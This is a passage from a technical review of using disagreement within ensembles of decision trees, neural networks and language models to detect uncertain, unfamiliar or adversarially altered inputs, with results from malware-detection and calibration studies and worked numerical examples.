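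The method relies on there being far more possible combinations of leaves than any training set can contain. For a data set of about 20,600 examples with eight features, Devos and colleagues found 385,214 possible combinations in an ensemble of only eight small trees. An attacker who changes just enough features to reverse the prediction may send the input to leaves that rarely occur together. Devos and colleagues prove that altered inputs have higher OC-scores on average if they reach such combinations, but experiments are needed to show whether they do in practice.

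They tested the score on eight data sets, which included web spam and images but no malware files. Some attacks barely reversed the model's prediction, leaving it with low confidence, while others were designed to cause a confident error. The table gives the AUROC for random forests, with the altered inputs counted as unfamiliar. The vote-based score is 1 − A calculated from the forest's predicted probability instead of the vote share.

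| Score | Low-confidence attacks | High-confidence attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Vote-based score | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Isolation forest | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The vote-based score worked very well against low-confidence attacks but much worse when the attacker aimed for agreement among the trees. For boosted trees, the vote-based score fell from 0.98 to 0.63, while the OC-score stayed above 0.9. One method of producing high-confidence attacks used only the model's predictions, so an attacker doesn't need to know a model's internal structure to cause a confident error.

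The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its neighbours. Both it and the isolation forest did poorly against low-confidence attacks, probably because such small alterations leave the input close to normal data. A distance check designed to find inputs far from normal data may therefore miss a slightly altered file.

The OC-score takes more computation than counting votes, but it took less than 0.2 milliseconds per input on six of the eight data sets. On the largest data set, comparing inputs with only 10% of the training examples reduced the time by 97% and had almost no effect on detection.

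Like other scores based on leaves, the OC-score can't distinguish the six-year-old from an 18-year-old with the same heart rate, or detect harm that the features don't show. None of the attacks in the experiment was designed to keep the OC-score low, but an attacker who knew about the check might try to do so.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani independently tested the OC-score in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, using four sets of network traffic, two of them from cars' internal networks. Its AUROC was 0.99 and 1.00 on two of the four sets but only 0.50 and 0.38 on the others. Neither the type of ensemble nor the number of trees explains the difference, since the method succeeded once and failed once with each type (random forests and boosted trees) and with each size (25 and 50 trees).

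Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's own method first calculates the regions where a small change to an input could reverse the model's prediction, then flags inputs in or near those regions. It was at least 98% accurate on all four sets and 5 to 115 times faster per input than the OC-score. Calculating the regions took 33 to 155 minutes. The method also requires an assumption about how much an attacker can change each feature.

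### Malware that changes over time

Malware also changes even when no one is targeting a particular detector. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transcending Transcend* that malware writers make money by evading app stores, antivirus companies and users, so they keep disguising their programs and finding new ways to attack. Security researchers use the term "concept drift" for the resulting mismatch with the training data.

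Barbero and colleagues use a form of conformal prediction instead of a fixed uncertain band. For a random forest, they suggest taking the share of trees that vote against an app's predicted class and comparing it with the shares for known apps of that class. The system quarantines the app if too few known apps had a share at least as high, and the threshold for "too few" can differ between the two classes.

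This accounts for the possibility that trees normally disagree more about malware than about harmless apps. But within each predicted class, the method ranks apps in the same order as the vote share, so it can't flag malware that the trees confidently classify as harmless.

Studies since 2016 have increasingly trained detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, compared ten detectors, including a random forest, using 16 confidence scores. They first trained the detectors on 67,953 Android apps from 2021, then retrained them each month with labels for 400 new apps, usually those the detectors classified with the least certainty. The main results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

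On average, 29.6% of the forest's errors in a month were among the 400 apps with the least certain predictions. Choosing 400 apps at random would have found 11.7%, and the best of the 16 scores found 30.6%. The forest's uncertainty was therefore useful for choosing which apps to review, but about 70% of its errors would not have reached a reviewer.

The signal also weakened over time. The chance that a randomly chosen error had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.64 in the last six. With only 50 new labels a month, it fell from 0.73 to 0.56.

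Herzog and colleagues also simulated an abstention rule, using the previous six months' scores to set a threshold that targeted 400 abstentions a month. Abstaining reduced the forest's F1 score on the apps it still classified from 37.8% to 24.7%. The F1 score is 2D/(2D + F + M), where D is the number of malicious apps detected, F the number of false alarms and M the number of malicious apps missed.

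This result does not mean that the forest made more errors on the apps it kept. Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 apps, with 50 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 50 misses. Its F1 score is 56% and its error rate is 8%. It then abstains on 30 of the correct detections, 15 of the false alarms and 10 of the misses. The error rate on the remaining apps falls to 5.8%, but the F1 score falls to 42% because the detector has withheld so many correct detections. An analyst can recover those detections by reviewing the withheld apps, but if nobody reviews them and users can install them anyway, abstaining makes the system less safe.

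The choice of confidence score made a large difference. Herzog and colleagues tested Barbero and colleagues' conformal method with a support vector machine and a neural network, rather than a forest, and found that it increased F1 on the answered apps by 6 to 7 percentage points. Distance from the typical members of each class was a misleading score. In one detector that used it, the 1% of apps that looked most typical had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the average. Malware that resembles ordinary apps could produce this pattern.

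Newer detectors can also learn when to abstain. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to label each app "harmless" or "malicious", or to "reject" it. Training rewarded the network for correct answers and for rejecting apps it would have misclassified, and penalized it for rejecting apps it would have got right. In tests covering several years, it beat the best standard detector by an average of 14.5 points in time-averaged F1. The gain varied widely between settings, with a reported spread of 12.9 points.

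In Herzog and colleagues' test, DRMD had the highest F1 score of all the detectors, 43.5%, and abstaining barely changed that score. But of the 1% of predictions in which it was most confident, 13.0% were wrong, and an abstention rule would miss these errors.

Any such rule should defer no more files than people can review. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to the Google Play Store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day. Reviewing every uncertain file would mean 46 reviews per 10,000 files at the uncertain rate of PDFrate's University forest (0.46%), and about 450 at the Android forest's rate (4.5%).

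Even a threshold based on recent scores doesn't keep the workload steady. In Herzog and colleagues' simulation, the target of 400 apps a month averaged 11.7% of new apps. The random forest came close, abstaining on 10.9%, but one neural detector abstained on 23.6%, which would have sent analysts about twice as many apps as planned.

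## Disagreement between neural networks

Many newer malware detectors are neural networks, as are most systems that classify images or text. If five networks each output class probabilities for an input, a program can calculate their total entropy, average member uncertainty and mutual information with the same formulas it would use for five trees. But networks differ from one another for different reasons than trees do, so the inputs they disagree on most may also be different.

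### What makes the networks differ

A neural network calculates its output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each based on a small batch of training examples. The networks in a deep ensemble usually have the same design and train on the same data with the same features, so they differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they receive the examples. These differences can be enough to make the networks disagree, because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and training may end at a different one each time.

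Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Reordering a network's internal units along with their connections, for example, changes the weights but none of the predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that nothing in ordinary training prevents the members of an ensemble from reaching the same solution.

A network also takes much longer to train than a tree, so most deep ensembles have only about five members. This makes the disagreement score for any one input imprecise. If the members' predictions follow a normal distribution, the variance of M predictions has a relative standard error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 8% for 300 trees and 71% for five networks.

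Bagging would add variety, but each resample leaves out about 37% of the training examples. A forest can make up for the weaker trees by averaging hundreds of them, but averaging only five networks helps much less. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, expect networks to do better with smoother resampling that gives every example a random positive weight instead of leaving some out.

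Experts disagree about whether to resample the training data for each member of an ensemble. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) cites statisticians who recommend resampling, which increases disagreement between members. The researchers who introduced deep ensembles recommended training every member on all the data, which probably reduces disagreement. Heiss and colleagues add that developers usually choose whether to resample, the learning rate and the batch size without considering how these choices affect disagreement.

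Feature subsampling, which exposed the attacks in the experiment with PDF features, is hard to apply to images. In hospital records, age always occupies the same column, so leaving it out forces a tree to use other evidence. A pixel's meaning isn't fixed in this way, because an animal may be on the left of one photograph and on the right of another. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours, so a network that receives a random half of them still gets much the same picture. Someone would have to design separate versions of the input to make one network rely on shape and another on colour, and each network might become less accurate.

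#### Training randomness and data sampling

Jain and Bates measured how much of the disagreement comes from random starting weights and data order, and how much comes from the training data itself. They trained a deep ensemble on each of several resampled versions of a training set. The average disagreement within these ensembles measures the first effect, and the disagreement between the ensembles' averaged predictions measures the second. For three of the four tasks, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 resampled versions, or 625 networks, plus another 25 on the full data as an ordinary deep ensemble.

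In the table, a value of 1 would mean as much mutual information as training randomness causes.

| Task | Training examples | Effect of resampling the data | Ordinary deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, 2 classes | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News articles, 4 topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

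Training randomness caused more disagreement than the training data in every task, and an ordinary deep ensemble captured most of the effect of that randomness. The data's effect corresponds to a forest's hidden variance, the part that doesn't show up as disagreement within a single ensemble. It made up roughly 10% of the total for CIFAR-10 (0.11/1.11) and 40% for the skin lesions, where the training set was small.

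By these figures, a deep ensemble misses less through its lack of bagging than one might expect. But Jain and Bates's theory assumes that the networks can represent the true probabilities, so neither part includes a bias that all the networks share. Their test inputs also came from the same data sets as the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show which source matters more for unfamiliar inputs.

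### Evidence in favour of the signal

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, credit Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, who introduced deep ensembles in 2017, with showing that the ensembles' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the predictions were right. Other researchers then found that deep ensembles were less overconfident than competing methods on data that differed from the training data. The usual explanation was that an ensemble's members have to agree where they share training examples but are free to differ elsewhere.

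In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* compared 14 methods, and a deep ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 had the highest AUROC, 0.902, for detecting photographs of other kinds of object. It came second, with 0.929, for very different images, such as handwritten digits and textures. A single network that made 20 predictions, randomly dropping half the connections to its final layer each time, reached 0.837 and 0.893 on the same two tests.

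The deep ensemble's disagreement was less useful for finding avoidable errors on familiar images. It scored 0.478, which put it eighth, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The average uncertainty of the ensemble's members did slightly better, at 0.450. The ensemble was also the most accurate of the 14 methods, at 95.9%, so a system using it would have fewer errors to find.

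DDU, a single network, came close to the five-network ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, with AUROCs of 0.899 and 0.935. It learns how the training images are distributed in its internal features and flags inputs that fall where training images are rare. Gillis and Trappenberg also place DDU and similar distance-based networks, which need little compute, among the best detectors. For a team that only wants to detect unfamiliar images, a deep ensemble may therefore use more compute than necessary.

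Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, studied networks that replace slow simulations of airflow and car crashes. They compared the uncertainty estimates from deep ensembles, dropout and a Gaussian process attached to a network. On the data set where they tested all three, each method generally gave higher uncertainty to the parts of a car's surface with larger errors. The best method varied with the data set and the measure of success. They warn that if an ensemble's members are highly correlated, its uncertainty will be low even when their shared prediction is wrong.

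### When each network is unsure

When a deep ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs well, disagreement between its members may not be the reason, since the members' own uncertainty might work equally well. Xia and Bouganis (2022) compared the two in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five networks of a common design, ResNet-50, on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The unfamiliar inputs came from nine collections, which included other ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise.

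The table shows AUROCs averaged over all nine collections, and for two of them separately. Energy is the score −log Σ exp(v_k), where v_k is the raw value that a network calculates for class k before it turns these values into probabilities. Energy is high when no class gets a large value.

| Score | All nine | Other ImageNet classes | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
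| Energy of a single network | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Average member uncertainty | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Total entropy | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average energy of the members | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

The mutual information of five networks did worse than the entropy of one. The ensemble still helped, because its average member uncertainty and its total entropy both beat the single network. Average energy, which doesn't measure disagreement, did best overall.

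Mutual information did badly because the networks were individually unsure about most of the unfamiliar photographs, and networks that are unsure can't disagree strongly. Suppose there are two classes. If half the networks give the first class a probability of 0.95 and half give it 0.05, the mutual information is 0.71 bits. If half give it 0.6 and half give it 0.4, the two halves still favour opposite classes, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits.

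Jain and Bates's analysis leads to the same pattern for small disagreements. With two classes, the mutual information in bits is approximately

variance / (2p(1 − p) ln 2)

where p is the average probability and the variance is that of the members' probabilities. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points gives about 0.006 bits when p is 95% but only 0.001 bits when p is 50%. The same spread therefore counts more than five times as much among confident members.

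Mutual information did better than the other scores on only one of the nine collections, ImageNet-O. This collection consists of unfamiliar images that its creators chose because a trained network classified them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members' predictions were more confident on these images, which left more room for those predictions to differ.

This helps explain why disagreement did so much better in Haas and Hüllermeier's tests on tables of numbers, where the networks became more confident on unfamiliar inputs. On most of Xia and Bouganis's photographs, the networks became less confident, and their own uncertainty was a better warning than disagreement. A developer can check which case applies by testing both scores on a withheld group.

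Xia and Bouganis also explain why averaging the networks' uncertainty helps even if disagreement is a poor score. Each of the five networks detects unfamiliar inputs, but they make different mistakes, which cancel out in the average. For example, one network may be confident about a strange bird that makes the other four unsure, but the average uncertainty is still high enough to flag it.

Later work hasn't settled whether a deep ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs better with disagreement or with total entropy. Hofman and colleagues' image tests in 2025 did not include total entropy, and the 2026 ranking of 14 methods used each method's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

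### Disagreement at the same level of uncertainty

Deep ensembles disagree more on shifted data. Abe and colleagues asked in 2022 whether this increase is a separate warning or happens only because the individual members become less sure.

They measured a prediction's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σ p(y)², which is 0 when one class has a probability of 100%. For an ensemble, it splits exactly into two parts:

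U of the averaged prediction = variance between members + average U of the members

The variance is summed over the classes. If half the members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05, the total is 0.5, the members' average is 0.095, and the variance is 0.405.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks. The shifted images included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs from another source, and images with artificial blur or fog. All the images showed classes the networks had learned.

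The expected variance between members was almost the same for familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The difference was only a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. The greater disagreement on shifted data therefore came almost entirely from images on which the individual networks were more uncertain. The result also held for ensembles that combined different network designs.

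#### What this means for a rule based on total uncertainty

A system that abstains when total uncertainty is high can still work well. Total uncertainty rises on shifted data because the members' own uncertainty, which makes up most of it, rises. If disagreement depends mainly on the members' own uncertainty, adding disagreement to it barely changes how inputs are ranked by uncertainty. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, total entropy and average member uncertainty had almost the same AUROC, 0.882 and 0.881.

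A larger single network might provide the same benefit as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues found that the variance between members equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. They compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network that performed about equally well. The ensemble and the larger network tended to improve most over a single small network on the same images.

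The result is a bigger problem for a system that treats ambiguous and novel inputs differently. If the ensemble's members are equally uncertain, on average, about a familiar but ambiguous scan and an unfamiliar one, they will probably disagree about equally on both, so the two scores won't distinguish the scans.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* supports part of this. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's disagreement and the average uncertainty of its members ranked familiar images similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. But the true values of these two quantities, as estimated from human labels, also had a correlation of 0.87. Networks may learn least well the images that people find ambiguous, so the two scores can be highly correlated and still measure different things.

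The shifted images Abe and colleagues used all belonged to known classes, so their result may not carry over to new classes. Xia and Bouganis tested new classes and found much the same pattern, except on textures, where disagreement was slightly higher at the same average uncertainty. Total entropy did a little better there than average member uncertainty.

### Wider networks disagree less

In 2024, Kirsch found that disagreement also depends on the size of the networks. The test used ensembles of ten small networks that recognise handwritten digits. As Kirsch widened the networks by adding units to their inner layers, their accuracy hardly changed, but the mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images of clothing.

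The gap between the average scores for digits and clothing also shrank, but the AUROC for telling them apart improved slightly. This was possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose familiar images score about 0.05 bits and unfamiliar ones about 0.20, and wider networks reduce these scores to 0.01 and 0.04. The order is unchanged, but a system that abstains above 0.10 bits would no longer abstain on anything. A team that switches to larger networks therefore needs a new threshold, even if detection is as good as before.

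The effect sometimes makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Fellaji and Pennerath reported in 2024, according to Kirsch, that detection became significantly worse in wider networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch also divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and used mutual information to measure the disagreement between the groups' averaged predictions. As the groups got larger, this measure gradually became worse at detecting photographs of house numbers. Comparing whole forests grown on the same data leads to the same loss.

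Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network itself acts like an ensemble. Its output combines signals from many units, so their differences average out, as they do between trees in a large forest. Two such networks would then agree even if their internal parts did not. D'Angelo and Fortuin offer the simpler explanation that the result of training a large network depends less on where it started. Training gets stuck at a poor solution only if every small change to the weights makes the fit worse, which is less likely when there are more weights.

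To test the idea, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of its weights. Together they had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained wide networks. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Kirsch deliberately looked for parts that differed. The extracted networks' total entropy was worse at detecting the clothing images than the original network's entropy, so recovering the disagreement did not improve detection.

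### Networks that process graphs

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested deep ensembles of graph neural networks on eight data sets and found an even stronger form of agreement between networks. A graph is a set of points connected by links, such as the atoms of a molecule or the sensors on a road network. In a graph neural network, each point repeatedly combines its own values with those of its neighbours.

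The table compares five methods on one task, estimating traffic speeds at places without measurements. The penalty is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a method is confident and wrong, so lower is better.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The same average and margin everywhere | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Deep ensemble of five graph networks | 13.6 | 2.39 |
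| Graph network with randomly varied weights | 13.4 | 1.32 |
| Gaussian process on the road network | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble's predictions were better than the overall average, but its margins of error were so narrow that it received a larger penalty than a method that ignored the input. The Gaussian process was less certain far from any measurement, while the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose where it had measurements.

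The other data sets were less extreme. Vieira and colleagues measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the right answers than a single network did. The gain was under 1% for classification and typically about 5% for predicting quantities, compared with roughly 20% in earlier work on images. The pattern was much the same with ten networks as with five. On deliberately shifted data, where errors grew, the gain stayed below 3%.

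For the tasks of predicting a quantity, most of the gain came from slightly better predictions. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the margin of error from one randomly chosen member. On two of the three data sets they examined this way, the combination did almost as well as the full ensemble, so the disagreement between members had added very little.

The networks made nearly the same predictions despite having different weights. If their weights had been the same, a network with the average of those weights should have worked as well as any one of them, but it generally did worse.

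#### Why the graph networks agree

Vieira and colleagues prove a limit on how much the members can disagree in tasks that require a prediction at each point. All the members fit the training data, so they agree at the points with known answers. Combining each point's values with its neighbours' tends to make predictions change little from one point to the next. If every member's predictions change gradually, so do the differences between members, which therefore can't become large within a few links of a known answer.

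Suppose, for example, that points are linked in a path and that a member's deviation from the ensemble's average is zero at a point with a known answer. If the squared changes in the deviation from each point to the next add up to at most 0.01, then the deviation four links away is at most √(4 × 0.01), or 0.2.

For members that fit the known answers exactly, the general limit is

V ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ

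V is the variance between members, summed over all points. ρ is the average roughness of the members' predictions, measured by squared changes across links, and E_min is the minimum roughness needed to fit the known answers. λ is small if some points are poorly connected to the known answers. Disagreement can therefore be large only if the predictions are rougher than necessary or some points are poorly connected to the known answers.

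Predictions can satisfy this limit and still be wrong. If traffic suddenly slows between two sensors, smooth predictions will all miss it, and the networks will agree on the wrong speed. Trees similarly agree beyond their last split because the model's design restricts them all in the same way. However, the limit doesn't fully explain the results, because a graph network with randomly varied weights did much better on the traffic data. Useful uncertainty is therefore still possible with smooth predictions.

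### Training networks to differ

Developers can try to increase disagreement by giving the members different designs or training settings, but they can also make it part of the training. D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed doing this in 2021 by making the networks repel one another. Their method measures the similarity of two networks as

k = exp(−‖w_i − w_j‖²/h)

where w_i and w_j are the networks' weights and h sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for very different ones. Each training step moves a network towards a better fit to the data and away from the networks most similar to it.

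Since networks with different weights can make identical predictions, a second version compares the predictions instead. In a test on a simple curve with gaps in the data, the versions based on predictions came closer to a slow but accurate reference calculation than ordinary deep ensembles and the versions based on weights, which were too confident in the gaps. On real data, D'Angelo and Fortuin report competitive accuracy and better uncertainty estimates.

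The method has drawbacks that ordinary deep ensembles avoid. The networks have to train together, because each network's updates depend on the state of the others, and the number of pairs to compare rises from 10 for five networks to 190 for twenty. To reduce the work, developers can have the members share most of one network and repel one another only in separate final layers. Gillis and Trappenberg date this approach to 2024.

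Repulsion based on predictions is also an indirect way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it compares the networks on batches of training examples, where they also have to give the right answers. Any extra disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is a side effect. Ginsberg's Detectron test instead trains models to disagree about the new inputs, but it has to repeat the training for every batch of them.

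Heiss and colleagues' method, JUCAL, rescales the disagreement between already trained networks using two constants. Changing c₁ makes every network more or less confident, while changing c₂ moves the networks' raw class values further from their average or closer to it. Suppose two networks have log-odds of 1 and 3 for a class, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 95% and an average of 84%. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the log-odds become 0 and 4, and the average probability falls to 74%. If both networks have log-odds of 2, the average stays at 88%.

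JUCAL lowers the ensemble's confidence mainly where the members already disagree, so it can change which inputs have the highest total uncertainty, which a simple rescaling of the disagreement scores cannot do. In Heiss and colleagues' tests on text classification, JUCAL reduced the penalty for confident mistakes by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five networks with JUCAL sometimes did better than 50 with ordinary calibration, and needed about a tenth of the computation for each prediction.

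JUCAL requires no further training, but it chooses its constants on validation data that resemble the training data, so they may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. If the networks agree completely about an unfamiliar input, c₂ has no effect, however large it is.

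## Disagreement between language models

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Few teams can afford to train five large language models from scratch as a deep ensemble, so researchers collect several answers to the same question in one of three cheaper ways.

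| Source of the answers | What varies | What stays the same | Errors that disagreement can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The random choice of tokens | All the weights | Any mistake the model makes consistently |
| Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model | A short round of extra training | The pretrained model and the data behind it | Mistakes from pretraining that the extra training leaves in place |
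| Separately built models | The weights, the design and some of the data | Much of the public text they learned from | Mistakes common in that text, and facts newer than all of it |

Repeated samples from one model measure that model's uncertainty, so they correspond to the average uncertainty of each tree in a forest rather than to disagreement between trees. If a model gives the same wrong date with a probability of 99%, ten samples will all contain that date about 90% of the time.

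Fine-tuned copies of a model differ more. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) keep a pretrained model's weights fixed and train several small sets of added weights. They train each set on its own resample of the training data, as in bagging, and with its own training settings. The copies are like trees that share their first splits and differ only near the leaves.

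Their system gives a single answer only if the lowest probability any copy assigns to it is higher than the highest probability any copy assigns to any other answer. If the copies' probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.80 for answer A and from 0.10 to 0.35 for answer B, the system answers A. If one copy gave A only 0.30, the ranges would overlap and the system would return both answers. The rule needs no threshold, but adding copies can only make the system more cautious. The system gave a single answer to 73–91% of multiple-choice questions and was right on 89–98% of those, depending on the model and data set.

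### Counting the effective votes

Nine models that make the same mistakes provide less information than nine independent ones. The effective number of voters measures how much less:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models, and r is the average correlation between two models' errors across questions, similar to Breiman's ρ for trees. By the earlier formula for a forest's variance, the average of n correlated errors has the same variance as the average of n_eff independent errors.

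With nine models and a correlation of 0.44, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.44 = 4.52, so the effective number is 9/4.52, or 1.99. Adding models doesn't help much, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, about 2.3 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the right answer for each was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli scored each model's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The correlation between two models' scores, averaged over all 36 pairs of models, was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The correlation of 0.44 comes from another test, in which the same models chose the better of two responses.

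Rewording the instructions barely changed the result. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Some correlation is inevitable because many models fail on the same hard questions. To estimate this effect, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.060, so how hard the questions are for people explains little of the overlap. However, the shuffling doesn't account for questions that are easy for people but hard for every model.

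The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli calculated that the vote would have been right on about 94% if the members' errors had been independent. On three other data sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although identifying the best member requires questions with known answers.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

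The correlation between two models' errors doesn't show whether they give the same wrong answer. This matters for an abstention rule because models that give different wrong answers still disagree, which triggers a warning.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

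| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of HuggingFace's have nine. Both figures are calculated as if a model picks at random among the wrong options. Real questions often have one tempting wrong option, which even models with nothing in common could choose. The excess over chance therefore shows that the models' mistakes coincide, but it doesn't show that shared training data is the cause.

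More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, possibly because they avoid simpler mistakes and fail mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option. A panel of better models may make fewer errors, but because those errors are more similar, the models may also disagree less often when they are wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, published in October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions and found even more overlap in their errors. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 had an accuracy of 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

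Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to correlated errors. Unequal ability probably contributed too, since the weakest model, with an accuracy of only 0.577, had as much weight in the vote as the strongest. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models.

They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers. That figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

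### What disagreement and agreement each show

An abstention rule based on disagreement can withhold a right answer because the models disagree, or release a wrong one because they agree. Correlated errors mainly cause it to release wrong answers.

For two models judging whether claims are true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both are wrong as

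p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates. Suppose each model is wrong about 200 of 1,000 claims. A system gives the first model's answer when the two agree and abstains when they disagree.

| Correlation r | Both wrong | Models disagree | First model's error rate when they disagree | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 50% | 5.9% |
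| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 50% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 184 | 32 | 50% | 19.0% |

When the models disagree about a true-or-false claim, exactly one of them is wrong. Because they are equally accurate, the first model is wrong in half of these cases, whatever the correlation. As the correlation rises, the models disagree less often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that they are right. With a correlation of 0.9, the system's selective risk is 19.0%, only slightly below the 20% error rate of the first model alone.

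In the middle row, the two models disagree on 80 of the first model's 200 errors, or 40%. Gorbett and colleagues found similar rates when they trained simple classifiers to judge claims from the internal activations of 15 models. The two classifiers in a pair disagreed on only 39% to 43% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted.

In Kohli's larger panel, the nine judges also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and sometimes split when the majority was right. They were unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on about 29 of these, or 9.1%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. They split on the other 681 pairs, and the majority was wrong on 251 of them, or 37%. A system that abstained whenever the panel split would have avoided 90% of the errors, but it would have answered for only 32% of the pairs and withheld 430 right answers.

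Unanimity was still useful, since unanimous answers had an error rate of 9%, compared with 28% overall. However, nine matching answers are weaker evidence than nine independent confirmations would be.

#### Finding errors that two models share

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for errors shared by two models that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the check misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

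They also trained a detector to pick out false claims that both classifiers had accepted. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random one of these false claims higher than a random true claim that both accepted, was 0.82 on data sets like those it was trained on. On new data sets it fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, so a developer can't assume that the detector will work on a new kind of question.

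### Evidence that disagreement still finds errors

When one model answers a question several times, disagreement between its answers is some indication of error. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compares the answers a model reaches by several reasoning paths. Across five models and three sets of questions, it reports error rates of 40% to 70% when few paths agreed and generally below 15% when all did.

Comparing different models can catch some of the errors that a single model repeats. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models of similar size from different developers. The answers were free text, so a second program rated how similar they were in meaning. Three scores follow from these ratings:

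- The model's own uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity among its answers.
- The total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers.
- The cross-model disagreement is the total uncertainty minus the model's own.

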